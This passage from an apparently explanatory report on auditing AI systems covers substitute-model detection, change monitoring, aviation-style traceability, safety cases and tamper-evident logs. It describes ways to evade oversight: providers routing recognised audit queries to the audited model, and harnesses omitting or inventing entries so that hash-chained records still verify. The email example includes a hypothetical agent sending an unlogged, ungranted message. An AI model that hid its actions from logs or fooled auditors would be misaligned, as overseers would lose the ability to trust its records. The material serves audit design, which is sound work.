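The company's own method scores each answer by how surprising it would be coming from the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, such as an undocumented temperature, and counts the answers that remain extreme outliers, as answers from a substitute model often do. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it detected a substitute answering 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 7% of the time, but this error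 rate assumes that the endpoints were honest, which the company judged from providers' documentation and a short probe. The method did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. In that setting it never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, and it detected 25% substitution 7% of the time.

*API-TAIL* requires the weights of the claimed model, which outsiders do not have for most leading systems. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a method that requires only a trusted endpoint for comparison. It asks the model for random digits or coin flips, because each model's answers deviate from randomness in a different way, and uses a pilot run to determine how many requests the audit needs. Where the claimed and substitute models differed enough for the method to work, it detected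 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. But it also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, which the researchers attribute to quantisation and differences in software.

These figures limit what an auditor can conclude. If a test has a power of 33%, two in three cheating providers will pass it. Under the three verdicts for claims about agents, passing such a test leaves the claim "this endpoint serves the audited model" undecidable. Passing a test with 99% power against a specified substitute, however, is decent evidence that this substitute was absent. A failure contradicts the claim only if the claim rules out whatever caused the difference. A provider that promises "the same weights at the same precision" breaks that promise if it quantises them, but one that promises only "Llama 3.1" can argue that it kept its word.

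### Watching for changes

Detecting that an endpoint has changed is easier than identifying what it is serving, because the auditor needs only the endpoint's past answers for comparison. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible next tokens. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. In the field, it found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights, whose users might have expected stability. Of the providers the researchers asked, two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of these said it made changes regularly. No one confirmed the 37 suspected changes, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

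Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on a large API marketplace returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a later method that needs only text. It searches for prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model changes which one is more likely. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed persistently, including the one at Together AI. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint a year.

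Frequent testing produces false alarms. If a test wrongly flags an unchanged endpoint 5% of the time, running it daily would produce about 18 false alarms a year. The four-month study limited false alarms by reporting only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, so it must have missed some smaller changes.

During the audit, an external auditor with inside access can hash the weights, run that exact model, and save its answers to a set of secret prompts. Afterwards it can send the same prompts to the public API and test whether the answers still come from the same distribution. Brundage and colleagues include such "statistical model signatures" among the methods for AAL-2, the second of their four assurance levels. The prompts must stay secret because a provider that recognises an audit query can send it to the audited model and everything else to a cheaper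 one. The auditor may not be able to run this test on a consumer product. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outsiders typically face a fixed interface, with no control over sampling and no view of internal logs. Hardware that attests to the program it runs would give stronger evidence, but the provider has to install it.

### Right about the part, wrong about the whole

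An identifier can be correct and still refer to a different version of a model from the one released. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The score ranked second, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version", as Meta's announcement mentioned, and not to the weights that people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. When LMArena tested the released model, it ranked around 32nd. If LMArena had published a manifest hash beside each score, and Meta had reported it truthfully, anyone who downloaded the model could have seen that it was not the version that earned the score.

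Brundage and colleagues call it an *abstraction error* when an auditor treats a part as if it were the whole, and they describe four ways this happens. Llama 4 illustrates one of these, *portfolio blindness*, in which the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and readers take it to represent the rest. Any of a frontier developer's other systems may be riskier than its flagship, including research models, previews for partners, versions trained further for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

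*Configuration drift* makes a finding outdated or incomplete even though the checkpoint stays the same. In three incidents in 2025, the version of the Grok chatbot on X ran with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. An auditor could not have detected the problem by hashing Grok's weights, because it was in the prompt.

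Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. The agent in the email example had one tool for reading documents and another for sending messages. Neither tool could leak a confidential file to a stranger on its own, so an auditor who tested them one at a time could pass both. An attacker can exploit the same gap by splitting a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions and asking them in separate chats. Conversely, strong controls around a worrying model can keep the whole system low-risk.

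The remaining error is to assume that securing a model's public API also secures its weights. A company may protect the API well, with logins, rate limits and abuse monitoring, but store the weights where an intruder can reach them. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

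These errors are why they want audits of whole companies, but that makes identification harder because an auditor cannot hash a company. The auditor needs an inventory of models, configurations, computing hardware and people responsible, and has to find out what is missing from it. A narrower audit can still be useful if the report identifies the release it covers and lists the assumptions under which the result would extend to anything else.

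### How aviation and SOC 2 reports deal with change

Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design separately from each aircraft built to it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a *type certificate* once a manufacturer has shown that a design, as defined by its drawings and specifications, meets the safety rules. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which requires that it conform to the approved design and be in a condition for safe operation. The equivalent for an AI system would be to audit a particular release and then check that each server runs that release.

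Manufacturers can still change a certified design. Minor changes go through simplified procedures, major changes need separate approval, and a sufficiently extensive change requires a new type certificate. If an aircraft has an unsafe condition that probably exists in others of the same design, the FAA issues an *airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order that identifies the affected aircraft and prescribes an inspection, repair or limit on operation. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft without complying. The system works because aircraft and parts have numbers and owners must register their aircraft. An auditor who found a dangerous flaw in a widely downloaded AI model could identify the weights by their hash, but would have no list of the people running copies.

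The FAA could identify every Boeing 737 MAX exactly, but part of the agency had outdated information about the design when it made its decisions. In 2017 the FAA approved the aircraft as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967. During development, Boeing had expanded the situations in which new flight-control software could push the nose down. The FAA group responsible for pilot training learned of this only after the first of two crashes, which together killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in 2019. In November 2020 it issued a directive that let each aircraft fly again only after its operator had installed a specified version of corrected software, among other work.

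Accountants distinguish between findings about a date and findings about a period. Companies that store or process data for others often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines their controls over security and sometimes also availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a specified date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively throughout a period, commonly six to twelve months, and describes the accountant's tests and results. For example, if a company requires two people to approve every change to its filters, the accountant confirms for a Type 1 report that the approval step exists, and for a Type 2 report also checks a sample of changes from the whole period for both approvals.

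Most tests of AI models resemble Type 1, because they show how one version behaved on the days of the test. BDO's audit of X covered about ten months, so it was closer to Type 2. Neither type covers the time after the report. Customers who need something more recent often get a "bridge letter", an unaudited statement by the company's management that it knows of no material changes since the audit period ended.

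### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include *validity conditions*, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users access the model, and criteria for what counts as a material change. After a material change, the certificate would carry a warning or drop to a lower level until the auditor had reviewed the change. Under their proposal, an auditor might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for API behaviour and configurations.

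Suppose an auditor has found that a public chatbot does not give useful help with biological weapons. The report could attach conditions like these:

| Event | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|
| New checkpoint, or further training of the old one | Lapses until the auditor repeats the tests |
| Lower numerical precision | Stands provisionally while the auditor repeats a sample |
| Rewording of the system prompt | Stands if a fixed set of test questions gives results within an agreed margin |
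| Looser filter, or a new exemption | Lapses for the users affected |
| New tool, such as web browsing | Lapses for conversations that can use the tool |
| Credible report of a successful attack | The auditor reviews the finding within a set number of days |
| Six months without any of these | Lapses, because attackers have had time to find new methods |

The last row matters because a finding about resistance to attack can go out of date even if nobody changes the system. A finding about a past event, such as whether two people approved a release in March, does not go out of date in this way.

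Strict triggers could do harm, because a company has a reason to delay an urgent safety fix if every change to a filter suspends its certificate. The aviation rules for minor changes partly avoid this. Brundage and colleagues also warn auditors against overreacting, but they acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold for a material change to an AI system, and that behaviour can shift gradually without any single change that looks important.

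Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Roughly, this is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that this amounts to a rule about whether a system remains the same over time. On his account, it does if it keeps its function, the requirements that define proper functioning (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability), and the degree to which it meets them.

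Ferrario applies this to a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During a respiratory disease outbreak, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. Overall accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. Ferrario agrees with the clinicians unless the original documents provided for the changes, because the new constraints and explanations alter the requirements. Under this test, an auditor who monitored only accuracy would have missed the reason for a new assessment.

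According to Ferrario, the Act has no comparable rule for two systems that exist at the same time, and largely leaves the matter to standards and sector-specific rules. His example is an airport authority choosing between two face-recognition systems from one vendor. They use the same models and passed the same tests, but one is faster and costs more. Whether they count as the same depends on whether speed was among the requirements. The gap affects auditors because a company may offer one model through its own app, its API and several cloud providers, and want to use one audit report for all of them.

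Ferrario presents this as a way of making such decisions open to inspection, and does not claim to have validated a procedure. To apply it, the parties would have to set a tolerance in advance, because accuracy varies from week to week and no system would remain the same system for long if "the same degree" meant exactly the same. Ferrario also combines the requirements into one overall level, so a provider could offset worse fairness with better accuracy unless each requirement had its own minimum. More modestly, he recommends that providers describe a system's intended purpose precisely enough to test, and report on trustworthiness in a standard form that allows comparison.

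An auditor may also have to revise its judgement of whether two systems are the same because it has learned something new, even if neither system has changed. Case proves that, in record systems, adding to the recorded history can overturn a passing verdict on records the auditor has already examined. Suppose a company lists two models separately and the auditor accepts the list. The auditor later learns from a conversion log that one model is the other in a new file format. The company's own rules treat such conversions as the same model, so the list was wrong from the start, although neither the models nor their entries have changed. An audit report should therefore give the date of the history the auditor relied on, as well as the version of the system it tested.

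## Linking each claim to its evidence so that others can repeat the check

A company can identify its model and test set exactly and still support a claim with a test of a different model. To catch this, an auditor needs *trace links*, which are records that connect a claim to the tests behind it and to the exact item tested. The auditor can follow these links in either direction. Developers of aircraft software have long kept such links, and engineers in that field have studied why the method breaks down for neural networks.

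### Traceability in aircraft software

The main standard for software on airliners is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The FAA accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

Developers who follow DO-178C work from requirements down to code in layers. The aircraft's designers assign some of their requirements to software. The software team refines these into high-level requirements, which state what the program must do, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. Testing has layers too. A test case sets out inputs and expected results, a test procedure gives the steps for running it, and the run produces a result. The team records which items in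 each layer belong to which items in the next.

According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (Pothon et al., 2012), links from requirements to test cases show whether the tests cover every requirement. Links from test cases to procedures show whether someone turned every case into runnable steps, and links from procedures to results show whether someone ran every procedure. DO-178C made these links a separate required record. They must run in both directions, but developers can choose the format.

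How much a team has to do depends on the worst that could happen if the software misbehaved.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to some people on board | 69 | 18 |
| C | Much smaller safety margin or much heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 |
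| D | Slightly smaller safety margin or heavier workload | 26 | 2 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

At Level D, the team must trace the high-level requirements to those that the aircraft's designers assigned to software. From Level C upwards, it must also trace the low-level requirements and the source code. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, sometimes adds instructions that no line of source code accounts for, and at Level A the team must verify those as well.

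A missing link means different things depending on the direction in which someone follows the links. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, tracing from design to code can reveal a missing function, where a design element has no code behind it, and tracing from code back to design can reveal an extra function that nobody asked for and perhaps nobody tested.

The backward check allows additions as long as someone explains them. A team may need a requirement that goes beyond anything in the layer above, which DO-178C calls a *derived requirement*. Pothon and colleagues note that the team must justify it and pass it to the people assessing the safety of the whole system. Code that the team has deliberately switched off may also stay in the product if it traces to a requirement.

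### A trace table for an AI claim

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers health questions and claims that the released model tells users to seek urgent care in at least 98% of the emergencies in its test sets, in English and in Spanish. An auditor puts the company's records in a single table, in which every cell has an entry but one link is broken. Readers can use the table to trace each claim to its evidence and back, a layout that NASA also recommends for software.

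| Record | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | C-1: at least 98% | C-2: at least 98% |
| Evaluation | E-14, run on 3 May | E-15, run on 21 April |
| Test set | EN, version 3, 1,000 cases | ES, version 3, 1,000 cases |
| Model tested (start of hash) | a41f | 9d02 |
| Raw outputs | File O-501 | File O-476 |
| Score | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| Release decision | R-88, 6 May, for model a41f | R-88, 6 May, for model a41f |

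The company released model a41f but ran the Spanish test on 9d02, an earlier checkpoint. Someone checking only that each claim had a test, a score and a signature would have passed both columns. The 99.1% may be accurate for the older model, and the released model may be just as good. But the table has no evidence of how the released model performs in Spanish, so claim C-2 is undecidable.

The auditor can then work backwards from a41f, searching the company's storage for every set of answers that this model gave. Suppose it finds a file of 1,000 answers to the Spanish test that no score refers to. It scores them by the company's own method and gets 96.9%, which contradicts C-2. Perhaps someone tested the release, disliked the result and reported the older one, or simply forgot to update a reference. The orphan to look for in an AI audit is a result that no claim mentions, rather than code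 without a requirement, as is usual in aircraft software. An auditor can find such a result only if the company kept it.

### Safety cases

Trace links show which evidence supports a claim, but not why that evidence is enough. Even if the health company repaired its table and got 99% in Spanish, a doctor might still object that the test cases read like textbook descriptions, while real users write things like "my chest feels funny".

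A *safety case* is meant to supply the missing reasoning. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In the health example, the claim might be that the chatbot handles emergencies well enough for release in Spanish, and the evidence is the test score. The argument consists of the reasons why that score supports the claim, for instance that doctors wrote the cases from real messages and that the chatbot misses 2% of emergencies, no more than the existing telephone service does. A full case also gives the context, such as the country and the version, and lists its assumptions, for example that users describe their own symptoms.

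Holloway and Graydon deliberately left the words "compelling, comprehensible and valid" out of the usual definition of a safety case, because a document can be a safety case and still be found bad when someone evaluates it. A developer's safety case is therefore something for an auditor to test. Unlike a folder of results, it lets a critic point to the particular step in the argument that fails.

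Holloway and Graydon also applied the method to DO-178C by trying to write out the argument the standard implies. At Level D, for example, the software is acceptable if its high-level requirements properly refine the system's requirements and the finished program properly implements those high-level requirements. Both parts rest on test results and other records. But when they looked for reasons why those records suffice, they often found none. In many places, all they could write was that meeting the objectives is sufficient for that level. By their account, the committee that wrote the standard broadly agreed that nearly all of the objectives were necessary, but agreed little about why, and even less about why a given objective belonged to one level rather than another.

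The industry uses the standard anyway, so a trace system can be useful before anyone has fully worked out its rationale. But Holloway and Graydon suspect that the missing reasons help explain why different assessors demand different things of the same kind of software.

Holloway and Graydon's other main finding is that DO-178C shows that software is correct, meaning that it does what its requirements say, but leaves safety to a separate process. In that process, other people identify the hazards, set the requirements and choose the level. A team can therefore follow DO-178C faithfully and still implement bad requirements. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would serve a field badly if its developers usually write their own requirements. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what their models must not do, so an auditor could find every link intact and still have to ask who chose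 the 98% figure.

### Machine-readable claims

Engineers traditionally write safety cases by hand, which is slow when a company changes its models every few weeks. Xiaofei Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026) proposes that the development software build and update the case automatically. The basic unit of Zhao's Composable Assurance Framework is a record with six fields, which the paper illustrates with an image classifier.

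| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | A fixed name for what the record is about | Robustness to small changes in the image |
| Description | The same in plain words | "Robustness against L2-norm adversarial attacks" |
| Metric | How someone measured it | Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with changes of limited size |
| Value | The result | 0.85 |
| Evidence | The model's hash and the location of the test log | A hash and a file path |
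| Context | The conditions under which the result holds | Model type, dataset and software version |

The evidence field is the trace link. It contains a hash, so a program can detect a mismatch like the one in the Spanish column. None of the six fields records who ran the test, which an auditor would want to know, although the framework allows for a digital signature.

The framework also has rules for working out new records from old ones. In Zhao's main example, a chatbot looks up answers in 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95. The company adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80. Instead of checking the merged collection, the software calculates its accuracy:

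(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92

This figure is correct for the documents if both inputs are right and the two sets do not overlap, but it does not measure the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. If half of all users ask about subjects that only the new documents cover, the answers draw on material that is, on average, (0.95 + 0.80) ÷ 2 = 0.875 accurate, even if the chatbot copies its sources perfectly.

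Another of the rules can overestimate robustness. When two classifiers vote on an answer, Zhao suggests taking the lower of their robustness scores as a conservative estimate for the pair, which would be 0.6 if they scored 0.8 and 0.6. But if both are right on only 40% of the inputs and disagree on the rest, the pair could score as low as 0.4, depending on how it breaks ties. An auditor should therefore treat a calculated value as a prediction to check, and label it in the record as unmeasured.

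Rules that make one record depend on another are easier to defend. A company can declare that a document-retrieval score counts only if another record shows that training finished properly. In the example, this means the error on held-out data stayed below 0.05 for the last ten rounds. The software can then block a release if a required record is missing or a value doesn't meet the company's threshold. It also keeps checking after release, when the example's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%. Engineers get an alert because the rate is above the 3% limit, and the system returns to the previous version because the rate is also above 4%.

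The links form a graph, which may be their most useful feature for auditors. When a dataset changes, the software can follow the links forwards and list every result that depended on it. The parties could then apply validity conditions automatically, because they could see which findings had lapsed and leave the rest in place.

Zhao offers the chatbot example as a proof of concept, with illustrative figures, and accepts that the framework works best for things people can measure. The framework would require a signed expert review for questions such as whether a system respects human values, and no program could replace that review. A release gate enforces only the thresholds people set for it.

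### Where the aviation method fails for neural networks

The trace table for the health chatbot stops at the model's hash. With conventional aircraft software, an auditor could go on to trace each line of code to the requirement it serves, but this is impossible for a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explains that people cannot interpret the individual weights, and that much of the intended behaviour is never written down as requirements because the model learns it from its training data.

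Engineers usually guard against untested code by measuring *structural coverage*, the share of a program's code that their tests have run, but this also fails for neural networks. In ordinary software, if no test reaches some part of the code, either the tests are incomplete or the code does something that no requirement calls for. In a neural network, every input activates all of the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. An unwanted behaviour, such as a hidden reaction to a secret phrase, therefore doesn't show up as untested code.

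The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with what it calls *learning assurance*. Developers must show, through planned and systematic work, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the trained model meets its requirements, and that it works on inputs that were not in its training data. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for data, training and checks on the trained model, turning the diagram into a W.

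To link the model to its data, a developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the datasets cover them, and documents every step from the raw data through the training runs to the final model. An auditor can then trace a model version back to the dataset and training run that produced it, but cannot trace a weight back to a requirement. If the developer converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer, the developer must also show that the conversion did not make the model worse. An auditor of a chatbot has the same concern when a provider quantises the weights.

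EASA does not treat this as equal to the old method for the most dangerous functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at Levels A or B and, at other levels, only models that finish learning before they enter service.

The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company and the agency chose this function because a failure would matter little, since it is rated Level D and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the results of tests against the requirements. The FAA agreed to a way of certifying the network on that kind of evidence without lowering the level of assurance.

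The two agencies also differ over what counts as good evidence. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, is writing a common standard for learned components, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. The FAA worries that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and includes too little about the finished product. It wants measurements of the deployed model, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data covers the whole range of valid inputs.

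The FAA's position is stronger for audits of AI companies. An auditor can learn where a model came from if its training run is well documented, but nobody can yet predict from such documents how a large model will behave. The documents still help auditors explain a bad test result and can show that the test questions were in the training data.

The standard, ED-324, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft due on 31 December. The first issue will go no higher than Level C and will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that do not change in service. Leading chatbots would not qualify, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs instead of supplying the right ones. No one could show that a dataset covers the full range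 of valid inputs to a chatbot either, because users can type anything.

EASA has begun to look at some of these harder cases. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a new issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present. It has also proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act.

### Working papers and re-performance

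A complete set of links lets someone else retrace an audit. Financial auditors must make this possible through their *working papers*, the file in which they record what they did. Under ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what tests the original auditor performed, what evidence those tests produced, and how the original auditor reached the main conclusions. The file must identify the items tested, for instance by invoice number, and record who did the work and when. ISAE 3000, which BDO used for its audit of X, has a similar rule.

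In the equivalent file for an AI evaluation, an outsider would need the records in the trace table, plus the system prompt, the sampling settings, the number of attempts at each question, the tools and time the model had, and the scoring instructions. If another AI model did the scoring, the file should identify its version. It should also list any runs the evaluators discarded and why, since discarding bad runs is an easy way to improve a score.

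*Re-performance* means repeating a step independently to see whether the result is the same. Scoring is the easiest step to repeat. For the health chatbot's English test, an outsider could run the same scoring program on file O-501 and expect exactly 985 correct answers out of 1,000. Any other number means that someone changed the file or the program, or made a mistake. If people or an AI model did the scoring, some disagreement is normal, and the auditor should measure how much.

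Repeating the test itself is harder because models choose their words partly at random. By the usual 95% standard, a second run of the English test could differ from the first by up to about 1.1 percentage points through chance alone, so any score from 97.4% to 99.6% would be consistent with the original 98.5%. That range includes the company's threshold of 98%. Even if the model's true rate is 98.5%, as many as one run in twelve would fall below 98% by chance, and a company that kept only its best run could inflate its score. The decision rule should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and use their average. With ten runs, the standard error of the average would be no more than about 0.12 points.

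Developers also retire models. Auditors of listed companies in the United States have to keep their papers for seven years, and a chatbot may be withdrawn well before then. An audit contract could require the developer to store the weights, the configuration and the software that runs them for a fixed period. Where that is impossible, others can still use the saved outputs to check the scoring. Tests of agents on live websites are harder to repeat because the sites change too. Evaluators can avoid this by testing on stored copies, though this makes the tests somewhat less realistic.

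If evaluators keep their test questions secret, outsiders cannot repeat the test, but publishing the questions lets developers train on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes later scores less meaningful. One compromise is to let a second auditor repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators can also publish a hash of the test set at the time of the audit and release the questions once they stop using them, so that anyone can confirm that these were the questions asked. The hash doesn't show whether the questions were good, but another team could check this by writing a new test from the same definition of the claim. If the model does much worse on the new test, the original was probably too narrow, or the model had seen it before.

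### What published evaluation reports leave out

Most published evaluations give readers much less than a file of working papers. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. It scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine points. Three were general points about whether the report justified its choices and stated its assumptions and limitations. The other six concerned who did the evaluation, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed the work.

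The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30), what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and how they had tested it (1.15). They scored lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on selection and payment (0.15), and no report received full marks on either.

- Seven of the 20 gave any information about resources, such as the level of access to the model, the computing power or the time available.
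- Three said anything about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these mostly described the people hired to provide a human baseline for comparison, not the evaluators themselves.
- Four said whether the report had gone through peer review or another quality check before publication.
- None said what would make its findings out of date.

These gaps matter for anyone trying to repeat the work. If one team fails to get dangerous answers out of a model in two days and another succeeds after two months, the results do not conflict, but a reader who does not know how long each team had could easily think they do.

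Twenty reports is a small sample. The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so a careless evaluation with full disclosure would score well. Four documents from a single company, Google DeepMind, scored between 0.56 and 1.44, which suggests that habit explains some of the gaps.

More recent evidence is mixed. Chaudhury's 2026 study of developers' claims found that incomplete descriptions of the test procedure were still a common problem. But METR's report on its 2026 investigation at OpenAI disclosed staffing, time, scope and payment, so it supplied much of what the earlier reports omitted.

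Laws, standards and company policies have so far put little pressure on evaluators to report more. Of the 21 that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, eight required or recommended that reports explain matters such as how the evaluators were selected and paid, and only two did so for the evaluators' access and resources. The researchers acknowledge that evaluators working to a release date may not have time to write fuller reports. But evaluators already know how many days they had, who paid them and whether the safeguards were switched on, and writing that down takes far less time than another round of tests.

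## Records that show what was left out

If the company in the health chatbot example had deleted the unreported Spanish answers, auditors still could not have determined whether its claim was true, even though a test had already contradicted it.

A record has *integrity* if nobody has changed it since it was written, and a set of records has *completeness* if it includes everything it should. Companies that offer signed or "tamper-proof" logs as evidence are offering integrity, which software can protect fairly cheaply, but these logs can still be incomplete and lack an event that matters.

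### What a hash chain can detect

A *hash chain* protects a log by making each entry's fingerprint depend on the one before it. If *e*₁ to *e*₄ are four log entries and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the fingerprints are:

*h*₁ = H(*e*₁)
*h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *e*₂)
*h*₃ = H(*h*₂, *e*₃)
*h*₄ = H(*h*₃, *e*₄)

Suppose each entry records one email that an agent sent. The table gives invented fingerprints, cut to two characters.

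| Entry | Fingerprint as first written | After someone edits entry 2 | If the agent also sent an email that it never logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3b | 3b | 3b |
| 2 | 7e | 04 | 7e |
| 3 | c1 | 9d | c1 |
| 4 | 58 | e6 | 58 |

Editing entry 2 changes its fingerprint and every later one. An auditor who recorded the final value, 58, when the log was written will now compute e6 and know that something has changed. The recorded value is called a *checkpoint*. Without one, whoever controls the log can edit entry 2, recompute the rest of the chain and hand over a log that looks consistent. A checkpoint also exposes the removal of entries from the end of the log, but it can't reveal changes made before someone recorded it.

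The last column is identical to the first because the unlogged email was not an input to any of the calculations. Numbering the entries would not reveal the omission either, because the software would number only the emails it logs.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, rank the protection of agents' records in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Even the highest level protects only what somebody wrote down. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a design that adds encryption and publishes fingerprints on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal because the recorder cannot ensure that every event reaches it.

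### Why the auditee's own log cannot support a claim

In State E of the email example, the agent's log for March has a hash chain and a valid signature. It records three emails with attachments to people outside the firm, but the mail gateway's log shows four such emails from the agent's account.

Zhao and colleagues give three possible explanations for why the fourth email is missing from the agent's log. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypasses the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. The authorization server has no grant for the email, so if the agent sent the email, it broke the policy. But the gateway recorded only the account, so auditors can't determine whether the agent sent it. The firm could prevent this problem in future by having the gateway record which program sent each message.

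Zhao and colleagues also prove a general result about such cases. They call a decision rule *sound* if it never returns a wrong verdict of "supported" or "contradicted". They assume that the audited party can leave actions out of its log but does not invent any, and that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them. The argument then compares two possible histories:

1. In one history, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, each with a valid grant, and logs both. The claim that every email had a grant is true.
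2. In the other, the agent also sends email *c* without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The claim is false.
3. The agent's log is the same in both histories, so a rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A sound rule therefore has to return "undecidable".

The same reasoning applies to any log in which every entry complies, because there could always have been a violation that nobody logged. So no sound rule can support a claim that no violations occurred from the auditee's records alone. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by outsiders don't change this, because an unlogged action alters none of them. A violation in the auditee's records would still disprove the claim.

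Soundness is a demanding standard, and financial auditors accept some risk of being wrong. An auditor might reasonably trust a log after reading the code that writes it and watching it run. The proof is consistent with this, but shows that the trust has to come from something other than the log. An independent record is not sufficient by itself either. If the agent can send mail without going through the gateway, the gateway's log has the same weakness as the agent's.

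Whether the second writer counts as independent also depends on who is being audited. Zhao and colleagues treat the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party, so a gateway run by another team in the same firm counts as independent. An external auditor usually has to treat the whole company as the audited party. If senior managers wanted an email to disappear, they could tell both teams to leave it out of their records. The auditor would then need a record from outside the company, such as one kept by a mail provider.

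### The Hearsay experiments

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well these points hold for real agents. The program that runs an agent, called a *harness*, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the only record of what happened. The researchers examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, looking for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. None had one, since thirteen kept nothing suitable and the other three kept only a log that the harness wrote. The survey did not cover products without public source code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

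In one test, the coding agent aider was given a hash chain and made to keep false records. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, even though aider left the model's reply out of the record in 14 of them and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other 14.

Records also lose information when nobody alters them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that looked complete but would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

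Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could notice that a record had been altered. They made one change to each of 115 records, by removing something, rewriting it or adding something that had never happened. Three AI models and a panel of people then judged, blind, whether each record had been altered. The last row of the table shows how a mechanical comparison with an outside record performed on a separate set of runs.

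| Reader or method | Altered records it called altered | Clean records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |
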